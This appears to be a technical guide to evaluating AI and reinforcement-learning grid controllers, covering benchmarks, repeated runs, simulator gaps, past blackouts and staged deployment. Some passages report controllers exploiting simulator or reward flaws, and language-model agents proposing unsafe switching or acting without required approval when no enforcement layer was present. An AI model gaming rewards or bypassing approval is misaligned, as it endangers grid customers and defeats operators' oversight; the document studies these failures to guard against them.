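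The benchmark has 800 simulated faults, each with five versions of the information available. In the clean version, every bus has a working meter and all reports are correct. In the worst one, called "conflicting", only 25% of buses have meters and 30% of the fault indicators are wrong. The agent can ask for more reports, send a crew to inspect a location for 45 minutes, or operate up to four switches. The score is the energy that customers go without over four hours, with more weight for commercial and industrial customers:

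regret = (agent's cost − best plan's cost) / (cost of doing nothing − best plan's cost)

If the best plan costs 100 units, doing nothing costs 500 and the agent's plan costs 180, the regret is 0.2. A regret of 1 means the agent's plan was no better than doing nothing.

Subrahmanyam and Choudhary tested five small open models with 3 to 24 billion weights. Each matched the best known plan in at least half of its attempts, so the median regret was zero. Average regret ranged from 0.08 to 0.15, but in the worst 5% of attempts, regret was at least 0.81 for the best model and 1 for two others. Operators who saw only the median would not know that the agent sometimes leaves customers without power for almost as long as if nobody had acted.

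Poor information increased every model's regret. Between the clean and conflicting versions, regret rose from 0.060 to 0.089 for Qwen 2.5-7B and from 0.065 to 0.158 for Llama 3.1-8B. In a separate test, giving the models the true state of the grid changed average regret by no more than 0.045 in either direction, so better sensors alone would probably not fix most of the bad decisions. When reports were noisy, two conventional methods had regrets of 0.054 and 0.060, compared with 0.089 for the best language model.

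The harder versions test slightly less than one would expect from their names. In the "stale" version, the meter readings carry an old time stamp but still describe the current state of the grid, so an agent can ignore the age of its data without doing any worse. In a real control room, that agent could close a switch onto a feeder whose load has risen since the readings were taken.

A separate program checked each switching action and rejected those that would break a rule. It rejected 15,706 actions, and a later simulation showed that 96.4% of them would have caused a physical violation, most often an overload. As a result, the agents never damaged the simulated grid, but they proposed an average of about one unsafe action in every five or six attempts. The checking program also had an advantage that would be hard to reproduce in practice, because it knew the true state of the grid. A real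 one would have to rely on some of the same faulty meters as the agent. (How to block unsafe commands on a real grid is a matter for the move to live control.)

### Reinforcement learning on Grid2Op

Language models are a recent addition to this field. For years, entrants in competitions run by the French grid operator RTE have used reinforcement learning to train controllers in its simulator, Grid2Op. *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to several agents that each control one region of a grid, much as regional control centres do. The simulator advances in five-minute steps over a week or a month. Lines go out of service for maintenance, and on the larger grids they also fail without warning. A line that stays overloaded for more than three steps disconnects automatically. The run ends when part of the grid separates or demand goes unmet.

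The agents have two kinds of task. In the first, they balance supply and demand by adjusting generators, curtailing wind and solar power, and charging or discharging batteries. In the second, they change the grid's topology by switching lines on and off or by splitting a substation. Each substation has two busbars, and every line, generator and load there can connect to either one. For *n* connected elements, the number of possible changes is

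2^(*n* − 1) − 1

A substation with seven elements has 63 possible topology changes, and one with 17 has 65,535. These changes cost almost nothing to carry out, so operators want to use them more. According to *RL2Grid* (2025), an earlier single-agent benchmark, operators still choose them by hand based on past practice because no method can find the best configuration of a large grid.

The table shows the average share of each run during which the grid kept operating, measured on two years of test data. MAPPO trains one agent per region, while PPO trains a single agent that sees the whole grid.

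| Controller | Topology, 14 substations | Generation and storage, 118 substations |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| PPO | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Do nothing | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Reconnect lines when possible | not reported | 0.34 |
| MAPPO, trained to avoid lost load and separation | 0.19 | not reported |
| MAPPO, trained to limit overloads | 0.04 | not reported |

The best controllers kept the grid running more than twice as long as doing nothing would have. That is progress on a hard problem, but far from what an operator needs. A run on the larger grid lasts a week, so a score of 0.67 means the grid ran for an average of 4.7 days.

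The last two rows are the most relevant for a tester. Both controllers learned with a penalty whose weight rises while violations exceed a set limit. They reduced violations somewhat, but one kept the grid running barely longer than doing nothing, and the other for much less time. The overload count may hide part of the problem because it adds up over the whole run, so a grid that collapses on the first day has little time to exceed the limit. Dividing the number of violations by the time survived would remove this advantage.

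On the topology task with 118 substations, even MAPPO failed. Marchesini and colleagues give four reasons. Very few of the many possible sequences of changes are useful, so the agents seldom find one by trial and error. A change that relieves a line in one region often overloads a distant line in another. All agents share the same penalty, which may arrive much later, so none can easily tell which of its actions caused it. Early mistakes are hard to undo because a disconnected line must stay out of service for some time. A single agent that saw the whole grid also failed in the earlier benchmark, so dividing the work between agents is not the main cause.

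A simple, popular rule leaves the grid alone until a line approaches its limit. This rule helped previous single-agent controllers learn faster, but with several agents on the 14-substation topology task, it reduced survival to about 0.2, apparently because the agents had too few chances to learn to work together.

Survival is also a weak standard. Grid2Op does not require a grid to be N-1 secure, meaning able to withstand the loss of any single component, so a controller can score highly while keeping the grid in a state where the next fault would cause a blackout. A tester can partly check for this by pausing the simulation at random times and removing each line in turn. The simulator also leaves out the fast changes in voltage and frequency just after a fault, and most of the behaviour of protective equipment.

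### Why one run is not enough

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it usually chooses its words partly at random. An average score doesn't show how often at least one of several answers is wrong. The difference can be large even when people answer easy questions. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark for language models, four people each answered the same 136 questions, typically in about a minute each. They got 91% of the answers right, but all four were right on only 63% of the questions, even though the researchers had already dropped every question that more than one of them got wrong.

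When an agent controls a grid, it also matters whether it fails the same tasks each time. Suppose two agents both succeed 97% of the time. One always fails the same 3% of tasks, so a tester can find those tasks and keep the agent away from them. The other fails at random, so keeping it away from particular tasks would not help. If it runs one task ten times, it has about a 74% chance (0.97¹⁰) of succeeding every time.

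Researchers summarise repeated runs in two ways. One counts a task as solved if at least one of several attempts succeeds, and the other only if all of them do. If an agent has an independent 70% chance of success on each attempt, it scores 99.8% over five attempts by the first measure and 17% by the second. The first measure makes sense if someone can recognise a good attempt and discard the others. Nobody can do that when an agent is sending commands to a grid, so the second measure is the right one there. For the same reason, Trashchenkov's benchmark repeats a run after a lost connection but never after a wrong answer.

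A perfect record is also weak evidence of reliability if it comes from too few runs. In *AgentiGrid* (2026), an agent set up and ran grid simulations in 120 sessions, using four language models, and matched an engineer's results every time. If the sessions were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.5%, at 95% confidence. If each model ran a quarter of the sessions, the limit for any one model is 9.5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 sessions without a failure. The task was also fairly simple, as the study acknowledges, and repeating it would not show how the agent would handle a harder one.

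Repeating the same case helps only if the agent's behaviour varies. In the feeder tests, the models always chose their most likely answer, so running a case again would have added no information, and the researchers needed different faults instead. They tested five versions of each of 800 faults. Because versions of the same fault are not independent, Subrahmanyam and Choudhary grouped them when estimating uncertainty rather than counting them as 4,000 separate faults.

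A sensible test for a control room would combine both kinds of repetition. The tester would choose several hundred operating conditions, vary the loads and the wording of the request slightly, and run each one at least five times with the exact model, harness and settings that the operator plans to use. The share of conditions in which every run was safe is more useful than the average score, and the tester should also read the logs of the worst runs closely. The tester would have to repeat the whole test after any update to the model.

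## Checking the simulator against the real plant

An agent that keeps a simulated grid running has shown only that it can control the simulator. A tester has to measure the simulation gap, the difference between a plant's simulated and real behaviour, before treating a good score in simulation as evidence about the plant. Power engineers have long experience of this problem. They plan grids with simulators, and after a blackout they can compare the simulators' predictions with recordings of what happened.

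### Where the gap comes from

*Sim2Signal* (Lavoe, Yao and Mohanty, 2026) divides the gap between simulation and reality in traffic-signal control into four parts, which also apply to a power grid. The real plant may respond differently because the simulator leaves out some physics, uses the wrong reactance for a line, or omits the protection software that disconnects equipment. The controller may receive different readings because a sensor is faulty or its data arrive late. Equipment may carry out a command slowly or only in part, or a human operator may take minutes to approve it. Finally, the simulator's score may reward something the operator does not want.

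A simulator that matches the plant at first may also become inaccurate as the plant changes. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) points out that temperature, radiation damage and mechanical settling gradually alter particle accelerators while their simulators stay the same.

### A delay that the simulator leaves out

A controller that works perfectly in a simulator can fail on the real plant if the simulator leaves out a single detail. Suppose a learned controller tries to hold the flow on line 1–3 of the three-bus network at 90 MW, 10 MW below the line's limit. Each extra megawatt of generation at bus 3 reduces this flow by 0.667 MW, so the controller raises generation there by 1.5 times any excess over 90 MW. A rise in demand then pushes the flow to 100 MW. The table shows the flow in each control period for readings of different ages.

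| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings arrive at once (MW) | 100 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| One period late (MW) | 100 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Two periods late (MW) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 100 | 120 |

The controller looks ideal in a simulator with no delay. But when the plant's readings are two periods old, the controller keeps correcting an excess it has already removed. The swings grow, and by period 9 the line is 20 MW over its limit.

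Let *e* be the deviation from the target, *g* the share of it that the controller tries to remove in each period, and *k* the delay in periods. Then

e(t + 1) = e(t) − *g* × e(t − *k*)

The deviation dies out only if *g* is positive and less than 2 cos(*k*π/(2*k* + 1)). This limit is 2 without a delay, 1 with a delay of one period, 0.62 with two and 0.45 with three. The controller here has a *g* of 1. Testing the controller on thousands of other demand patterns in the same simulator would not reveal the problem, because the simulator leaves out the delay.

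### The western outage of 10 August 1996

On 10 August 1996, the grid of western North America broke into four islands and 7.49 million customers lost power. Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt compared recordings of the event with simulations in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (1999). All three worked for the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the Pacific Northwest's transmission grid.

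The trouble began when a line carrying 1,300 MW sagged close to a tree and tripped. Its power shifted to other lines and loaded some to 115% of their thermal ratings. Five minutes later, two parallel lines failed, and generators at the McNary hydro plant began to trip because their protection malfunctioned. Power then swung back and forth between regions about once every four seconds. The swings grew, and 75 seconds after the first generator tripped, the lines between Oregon and California disconnected.

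The engineers fed this sequence of failures into the standard model, which combined data from the western utilities. In the simulation, the swings died out, the voltage did not decay, and the frequency dipped only 60% as far as it really had. Planners who relied on this model would have expected the grid to survive. The engineers had to make five changes before the simulation resembled the recordings.

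| Part of the grid | Standard model | Real behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-current link to southern California | Held its power constant | Reached its control limits, changed mode and added to the swings |
| Automatic generation control | Absent | Raised output at three hydro plants, which put more stress on the lines |
| Large steam plants | Responded to falling frequency at once | Could take minutes to respond |
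| Voltage control in the lower Columbia area | Lacked plant-level controls and limiters | Restricted reactive support; an operator also reduced it by hand at one plant |
| Customers' loads | Simple formula (constant current) | Many motors, in air conditioners and irrigation pumps |

Four of the five changes concerned controls or the people operating them, and none concerned the transmission line equations. A tester who checked only whether the simulator solved the power flow equations correctly would have missed all five.

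With the changes, the simulated swings grew too. The table gives their frequency and damping ratio, a measure of how quickly a swing dies out. A negative ratio means the swing grows.

| Stage | Recorded | Revised simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the swings | 0.266 Hz, 0% | 0.247 Hz, 0% |
| After automatic control raised output | 0.242 Hz, −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, −2.62% |
| Just before the break-up | 0.217 Hz, −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, −6.35% |

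At −7.62%, each swing is about 1.6 times as large as the one before, compared with 1.5 times at −6.35%. The match is close, but the engineers had adjusted the model to this event. The simulation still had too much damping after their other changes, so they changed the loads last. Kosterev later told NASPI (2013), a group that promotes synchronised grid measurements, that engineers can tune a load model to reproduce past events, but that it predicts future ones only in principle, not in detail.

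The outage led to better data. According to CIGRE US National Committee's *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015), the regional coordinating council began requiring performance tests of western power plants, with updates every five years, and used the results in its models.

### Solar plants near Odessa, Texas

Newer equipment has brought new gaps between simulators and real plants. On 9 May 2021, a surge arrester failed at a gas-fired plant near Odessa, Texas, and the plant lost 192 MW of output. A circuit breaker cleared the fault within 50 milliseconds, and the voltage recovered almost immediately. Yet solar plants up to 200 miles away cut their output by a combined 1,112 MW, and wind plants cut theirs by 36 MW.

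NERC and Texas RE's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021), a report by the North American grid's reliability standards body and its Texas counterpart, found that the fault itself had not forced any of the solar or wind plants off the grid. The plants' protection and control settings caused the loss. Some inverters, which convert the panels' direct current into alternating current, lost track of the grid's phase angle, and others reacted to an overvoltage lasting less than one cycle. A test that removed only the 192 MW lost at the gas plant would have covered a seventh of the real loss.

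Conventional simulations of grid dynamics are not detailed enough to represent these settings. Electromagnetic transient simulations are, because they model the voltage and current waveforms themselves. NERC and Texas RE concluded that such studies should have found all the problems before the plants were connected, but that few companies carried them out. Solar plants near Odessa tripped in a second major disturbance in 2022.

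Plant owners had to document that their protection would not trip within a specified range of voltages, measured where the plant connects to the grid. Auditors checked the documents, but plants still tripped within that range because some inverters respond to the voltage at their own terminals. According to slides by NERC staff, published by ESIG, an association of grid engineers, people in the industry told NERC that tests of model quality "are not supposed to check model accuracy", which encourages manufacturers and plant owners to supply models that look good in a simulation. Some admitted that their models intentionally differed from the equipment. A tester should therefore ask for a comparison between the model and a recorded response of the same plant, with the same software and settings.

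### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the European grid operators' association ENTSO-E, the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal was the first in Europe caused by overvoltage. On a transmission grid, absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to the active power they produced. Such a plant that absorbs 20 Mvar (megavars, the unit of reactive power) while producing 100 MW absorbs only 10 Mvar when its output falls to 50 MW, even if the voltage is already too high.

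Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes how this developed. In the half hour before the collapse, operators reduced exports and reconnected lines, which calmed two episodes of oscillation but also raised the voltage. From 12:32, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW and absorbed less reactive power. A transformer near Granada tripped on overvoltage at 12:32:57, disconnecting 355 MW. Another 727 MW disconnected at 12:33:16, and 928 MW more within the next two seconds. Each disconnection further reduced the absorption of reactive power and raised the voltage. By 12:33:19, the peninsula was losing synchronism with the rest of Europe.

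A simulator that omits the plants' protection settings can miss a chain of disconnections. Suppose the voltage is 434 kV and there are four solar plants, each absorbing enough reactive power to lower the voltage by 2 kV. One fails, and the voltage rises to 436 kV. If the others are set to disconnect at 435, 437 and 439 kV, each disconnection triggers the next, and the voltage ends at 442 kV. A simulator without these settings would put the final voltage at 436 kV.

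A test based on the DC approximation cannot represent any of this, because it leaves out voltage changes and reactive power. It would register each disconnection only as a loss of megawatts. The operators' measures against the oscillations would also appear to have no side effects, so a controller trained on it could learn to use them while ignoring their effect on voltage. An AC power flow calculation includes the voltage rise, but the tester needs a dynamic simulation with the plants' real settings to find out which plant trips next.

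Those settings were hard to know. Some generators disconnected at voltages below the required threshold, and rooftop solar systems, which grid operators could neither see nor control, also tripped. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, and some generators were required to stay connected only up to that voltage, which left little or no margin. Operators also had to manually switch on the reactors, which absorb reactive power. ENTSO-E reports that about 58% of reactor capacity was connected at 12:32 and that operators had no time to connect the rest.

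The panel's simulations suggested that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the rotating mass that slows changes in frequency, would not have kept the peninsula synchronised, according to a passage of the final report quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*. Automatic schemes to disconnect customers worked as intended, but engineers had designed them mainly for a shortage of generation. A controller trained only on shortages would have had the same weakness.

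### How learned controllers exploit simulator errors

Training in a simulator, like planning with a world model, favours actions whose predicted outcomes are better than their real ones. Suppose a planner compares 100 actions, each of which would put 100 MW on a line. The simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 MW. If the planner picks the action with the lowest predicted flow, that prediction will average about 87.5 MW. The chosen action will therefore look about 12.5 MW better than it is, even though the simulator is unbiased.

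*Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) examined a simulator in which a robot that hit a wall slid along it. Controllers learned to use this sliding as a shortcut, which did not work with a real robot. The correlation between success in simulation and in reality was 0.18, but rose to 0.844 after the researchers adjusted the simulator's settings. A grid controller could learn a similar trick in the Grid2Op simulator. It could repeatedly overload a line for the three steps that the simulator allows and then relieve it for one, but a real line might not have time to cool in that one step.

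A learned simulator can also be wrong about situations missing from its training data. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) rebuilt simulators of a four-legged robot from 10,000 rows of recorded data, none of which showed a fall. The simulators predicted held-out recordings accurately. Controllers trained in one type of learned simulator fell there in at most one of 512 episodes, but fell in all 80 test episodes outside it. In the learned simulators, the failed controllers had moved into states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the original developers' controller. A tester can calculate this distance before any trial, and a large value is a reason to distrust the simulated score.

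The error can also be in the scoring. *SolarChain-Eval* (Ou, Xu and Zhang, 2026) simulates an energy market with 50 sites in five Chinese cities. Some of the solar generation reported to the market is invalid, for example because it exceeds what the panels could physically produce. Each hour, an agent decides how much of the reported energy to back, and its reward rises with the amount the market matches to demand. Suppose 8 MWh of the reported energy is real, 2 MWh is invalid and demand is 10 MWh. An agent that backs everything earns credit for almost 10 MWh, although customers can receive only 8 MWh.

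A physics penalty normally discourages this. When the researchers removed it from training, the average amount of invalid energy that the agents backed rose from 0.1146 to 0.2012 MWh. When they added a language model auditor that could revise risky actions, the amount still rose from 0.1181 to 0.1901 MWh, so the auditor did not make up for the missing penalty.

A simple fixed rule, which involved no learning, backed 0.1803 MWh of invalid energy. Without the penalty, the three types of trained agent backed 4% to 24% more than that. Most of the increase from removing the penalty seems to come from agents no longer avoiding invalid energy, and a smaller part from agents favouring it. Their rewards also rose by about 23 points, but almost all of that came from no longer subtracting the penalty. Rewards calculated in different ways are not comparable, so a tester should compare physical quantities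 instead.

### Simulated and real success rates

*SO-101 Bench* (2026) ran the same robot controllers on matching tasks in simulation and on a real arm. Every controller did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Among the paired attempts with different outcomes, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only in reality. GR00T N1.7, for example, put a single object in a bin in all nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones. The real bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm easily knocked it out of place. The simulated bin's incorrect weight seems to explain much of the failure.

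*SO-101 Bench* recommends treating simulated success as an upper limit on real success, but this does not hold everywhere. In *SimFoundry* (2026), the gap runs the other way:

| Controller | Stacking dishes, real | Stacking dishes, simulated | Storing a marker, real | Storing a marker, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 100% | 34% | 48% | 4% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 64% | 60% | 20% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% | 32% | 0% |

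The simulator still ranked the three controllers correctly, except that it put one above another when the two were equally good at stacking real dishes. The ranking helps a developer choose between controllers, though three is a small sample. An operator cannot use it to estimate how often the chosen controller will fail.

The ranking of controllers can also change from one simulator to another. *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning* (2026) trained controllers for a virtual power plant, a group of small energy resources managed as one, in a fast simulator that treated the network as a single bus. It then tested them in OpenDSS, a more detailed simulator. The cost of the controller trained by reinforcement learning rose by 12%, from 33,785 to 37,816, while that of a controller based on the language model Qwen3-8B rose by 8%, from 34,025 to 36,876.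 The reinforcement learning controller was therefore slightly cheaper in the training simulator but more expensive in OpenDSS. Testing in a second simulator is an easy way to find results that depend on the simulator, although both simulators may share an error that a test on the real plant would reveal.

### Replaying recorded disturbances

Ghosh observes that the most informative conditions in a critical plant, such as faults and breached limits, are the ones a careful operator refuses to create. Recordings of past disturbances are therefore especially valuable. To replay a disturbance, the tester sets the simulator to the plant's state just before it, applies the recorded sequence of faults and commands, and compares the simulated response with the recording.

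The tester should decide what has to match before comparing the simulator with the plant. For the 1996 outage, Kosterev and colleagues required the simulation to match the recording in four respects: the frequency and damping of the swings, the change in the direct-current link's behaviour, the average course of voltages, flows and frequency, and the timing of the swings in different places. An average error over the whole recording could hide the instability, because most quantities barely change between faults.

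If the whole simulation fails, the tester can look for the faulty part by testing one plant at a time. The tester feeds the voltage and frequency recorded at the plant's connection point into the plant's model and compares the model's power output with the recorded power. Errors in the simulation of the rest of the grid then cannot affect the result. This test requires phasor measurements, which are time-stamped readings of the size and angle of voltages and currents, taken many times a second. Huang, Yang and Kosterev (2008) also used phasor measurements to correct a model's parameters with an extended Kalman filter, which adjusts its estimates after each reading according to its prediction error.

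Robot developers use a similar test. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) took the commands from real attempts, replayed them in a simulator, and checked whether the outcome was the same. When the robot packed toys, real failures that became successes in the simulator were more common than the reverse, probably because the simulator simplified contact or friction. When it pushed a block, the opposite error was more common. A tester should count the two kinds of error separately, because an operator who trusts a false success may damage equipment.

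Replay checks the simulator only under the commands that past controllers gave, so the tester should also compare the states the new controller reaches in simulation with the recorded ones. Where no recorded state is similar, the tester should treat the simulated results as unconfirmed. Trials on live equipment can later supply some of the missing data.

### Refitting on some events and testing on others

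When a replay fails, engineers adjust the simulator's parameters, and several adjustments may fit the same event. Suppose the demand at bus 3 is 100 MW. During a fault, the voltage drops to 90% of its nominal value and demand falls to 81 MW, and the recording ends before the voltage recovers. All the demand may vary with the square of the voltage (100 × 0.9² = 81). Alternatively, equipment that draws 10 MW may disconnect below 92% voltage, while the remaining 90 MW of demand varies in direct proportion to the voltage (90 × 0.9 = 81).

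| Situation | Demand if it follows the square of the voltage (MW) | Demand if a tenth disconnects (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| First event, voltage at 90% | 81 | 81 |
| After the voltage recovers | 100 | 90 |
| Second event, voltage at 95% | 90 | 95 |

The first event is consistent with more than one explanation, but a second event at 95% voltage can show which is right. A controller trained with the wrong explanation might predict that the full 100 MW of demand will return after a fault and call for 10 MW too much generation.

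The tester should therefore set some events aside before anyone refits the model. These should be of a different type from the events used for fitting, such as the loss of a generator if the fitting events were all line faults. If the developers refit the model after seeing the results on the reserved events, the tester needs new ones. With only one recorded event, as in the 1996 study, the tester can show that a model reproduces that event but has little evidence that it will predict the next disturbance.

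### Varying the uncertain parameters

Refitting still leaves a range of values that agree with the recordings. The tester should run the controller across that range and look for combinations that make it fail, because changing one parameter at a time can miss them. For example, if the controller for line 1–3 removes only half of the deviation in each period, *g* is 0.5. It then tolerates a delay of two periods, for which the limit is 0.62. If each megawatt at bus 3 has 30% more effect than expected, *g* is in practice 0.65, which is harmless without a delay. With both the delay and the stronger effect, *g* exceeds the limit and the swings grow.

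A test report should state the range of each parameter and its source, the share of parameter combinations in which the controller stayed within limits, and the worst violation. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) notes that some failures can be far more serious than others, so the report should also describe the failures.

Developers can vary parameters during training as well, a method called domain randomization. They draw a new set of parameters ξ for each simulated episode and search for the policy π with the highest average reward over all of them:

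maximise over π: average over ξ of R(π, ξ)

The controller then cannot rely on one exact value for the delay or a bin's mass. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* cites two groups that used this method to move controllers from simulation to real accelerators with little or no further training.

The method makes the controller slower to correct deviations. If the delay for line 1–3 varies between zero and two periods in training, a suitable controller must keep *g* below 0.62. With a *g* of 0.5 and no delay, it takes four periods to bring a 10 MW deviation below 1 MW, where the original controller needed one. It also still fails at a delay of three periods, which was outside the training range. Because training maximises average performance, a rare combination of parameters can remain dangerous if the controller does well on the others.

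It may be better to find out which conditions apply. Lavoe and colleagues compared 18 ways of reducing the gap in 33 settings and found that the most effective ones generally estimated what had changed rather than making the controller insensitive to change. No method was reliable everywhere, and one that helped in one case could fail in another, except when the gap was in how commands were carried out. The two approaches can also be combined. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions an earlier success in which developers randomized a simple simulator and gave the controller a memory so it could infer the plant's behaviour from recent responses.

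Randomizing the simulator's parameters cannot add a mechanism that the simulator lacks. For example, the standard model of 1996 had no automatic generation control, and no choice of parameter values would have added it. Before choosing parameter ranges, a tester should therefore check that the simulator represents all of the plant's protection settings, control software and operating procedures. The ranges should come from measurements of the plant and extend beyond those used in training, so that the test includes conditions the controller was not trained on.

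## Moving from simulation to live control in stages

A simulator that reproduces every recorded disturbance can still be wrong about commands that no past controller gave. Developers therefore hand over control in stages. Each stage exposes the learned model to one more part of the real system while limiting the damage it can do. The model must pass a stated test, called a gate, before it gets more control.

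*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, describes a plan of this kind. The plan is to train a controller in a simulator, test it on a small physical cooling system, let it calculate commands in a working data centre without carrying them out, and finally let it control a non-critical part of the cooling under supervision. The table gives a fuller sequence, with criteria that a tester could adapt to a particular plant.

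| Stage | What it adds | What counts as passing | What sends the model back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | Real readings, including faulty ones | Predicted effects match known ones for each type of command | An effect with the wrong sign, or a prediction that ignores the command |
| Shadow mode | Live readings as they arrive | No unsafe command; engineers can explain every large disagreement with the existing controller | An unsafe command, or one based on a bad reading |
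| Real control hardware with a simulated plant | Real delays and computing limits | Every command arrives on time, and the fallback takes over whenever it should | A missed deadline, growing swings or a failed fallback |
| Advice to operators | The plant's response to accepted suggestions | Measured effects match predictions | A suggestion that would have broken a limit, even if the operator rejected it |
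| Control within narrow bounds | The plant's response to all the model's commands | No broken limits, and results at least as good as the old controller's in similar conditions | A broken limit, or frequent blocked commands |
| Wider control | More equipment, larger commands, other seasons | The same, separately for each extension | The same, or a change that earlier tests did not cover |

### Replay and shadow mode

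In replay, the tester feeds recorded readings to the model and examines its predictions and commands. Replaying disturbances to check the simulator is a separate test. A model needs more than a low prediction error to pass, as Luo, Paduraru and colleagues from DeepMind, Google and the building company Trane found in trials at two chiller plants, which make cold water for air conditioning (*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). One plant served a university campus, and the other served a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

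The team had less than a year of logs from the existing controller, which followed fixed rules. Many settings hardly changed in those logs, so the model learned to predict well without using the commands. The team discovered this with what they call unit tests. Each test takes one recorded state, changes one command and compares the change in the prediction with the change engineers expect. For example, one test moves a chiller's temperature setting half a degree up or down from 42°F and measures the change in predicted energy use. The team combined a few dozen such relationships into a score, which became their main criterion for deploying a new model. They sometimes accepted a larger prediction error for a more realistic response to commands.

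In shadow mode, the model receives live readings and calculates commands, but the software only records them. This reveals problems that have been removed from a cleaned archive, such as missing readings and stuck sensors. It also shows where the model's commands differ from the existing controller's, though these differences are not necessarily mistakes. At one chiller plant, the old rules used a constant temperature setting for the water from the cooling towers, while the learned controller usually chose a lower one. This increased the towers' power use but reduced the chillers' by more. A gate that required matching commands would have rejected these energy-saving settings.

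Shadow mode never shows how the plant responds to the model's own commands. The learned controller from the previous section is meant to hold line 1–3 at 90 MW, but it receives its readings two periods late. When the flow rises to 100 MW, it requests 15 MW more generation at bus 3, which is the right correction. In shadow mode, the existing controller brings the flow back to 90 MW, the learned controller's requests shrink to zero two periods later, and the log shows no fault. If the learned controller were in control, it would overcorrect and cause growing swings. Another year in shadow mode would not reveal the fault, because the learned controller's commands never affect the readings it receives.

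### Real control hardware with a simulated plant

A hardware-in-the-loop test connects the real control computer and its network to a simulated plant. The simulated plant responds to the model's commands, so if the hardware causes the two-period delay, the growing swings will appear in the test. The test still depends on the simulator's physics, so it can complement shadow mode but not replace it.

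Timing matters most where the plant changes quickly. PACMAN, a framework from Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, runs learned models on DIII-D, a fusion device in San Diego that holds plasma (hot, electrically charged gas) in a magnetic field. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes five experiments. The table compares each model's run time with the time available.

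| Task | Time to run the model (ms) | Cycle or target time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Control heating with a policy from reinforcement learning | 0.8 | 50 |
| Avoid an instability called a tearing mode | 0.6 | under 10 |
| Predict bursts of energy at the plasma's edge | 0.2 | 2 |
| Suppress waves driven by fast particles | 0.65 | about 5 |
| Adjust density and rotation | 15 | 20 |

The last controller uses the largest share of its cycle, about three quarters. Its neural network takes 4 ms, and an optimisation program then takes up to 10 ms. A tester should measure the slowest runs under full load, since a controller that averaged 15 ms would still overrun its cycle if one run in a thousand took 25 ms.

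The hardware also limits the model's size. One of PACMAN's tools for converting neural networks into fast code can handle files of only about 3 MB, so the model that runs on the device may have to be smaller than its developers would have chosen. The tester has to check the converted version. PACMAN also lets a team replace the edge-burst model's prediction with a value of their choice, so they can check whether the rest of the control system reacts correctly without waiting for a rare alarm.

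### Advice to operators

Google's data centres went through an advisory stage. In 2016, the company introduced a system that recommended cooling settings, which operators vetted and carried out. Its developers reported a 40% cut in cooling energy. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), Lazic and colleagues later criticised that figure because it was not peer reviewed or reproducible.

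While the model only advises operators, the tester can see how the plant responds to the suggestions they accept, but not to those they reject. Suppose operators accept 90 of 100 suggestions and all 90 work, but the ten they reject would each have overloaded a line. The accepted suggestions show no failures, yet under direct control one command in ten would have caused an overload. The tester therefore also needs a record of the rejected suggestions and the operators' reasons for rejecting them.

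If the adviser is a language model, the software has to prevent it from acting without approval. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) tested an assistant for grid control rooms. A separate layer of software enforced four safety rules and took every number shown to the operator directly from the calculation programs. The rules held in all 1,416 runs with four language models. Without the layer, the same model carried out every action that should have needed approval. The rules limit what the assistant may do, but they don't make its advice right, and it failed 6.3% of its tasks.

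Operators may want to leave this stage for practical reasons. Google's operators said that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so the company developed direct control. At DIII-D, nobody could approve each command in time. A focused operator reacts within seconds, Rothstein explains in gHale's *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (2026), while PACMAN typically repeats its whole calculation about every 20 ms. People can review the data between experiments but have to rely on automatic limits during them.

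### Checking each command before release

A runtime check is a separate program that examines every command before it reaches the equipment. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, built one for language-model agents that operate grids. It works in four steps:

1. The agent proposes a command in a fixed format, such as "open line 1–3". The check rejects commands with impossible values or unknown equipment.
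2. The check copies the latest estimate of the grid's state and calculates the flows that would follow from the command.
3. It tests whether the grid would stay connected, whether lines and generators would stay within their limits, and whether the command would disconnect too much demand.
4. If the command passes every test, the check releases it. Otherwise it blocks the command, lists the broken limits and refers the decision to a person or a separately certified controller.

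On the three-bus network with the dispatch of 90 and 60 MW, the check would block a command to open line 1–3, because that would overload line 2–3. However, because the check tests only the state immediately after a command, it would have allowed the dispatch itself, which is not N-1 secure.

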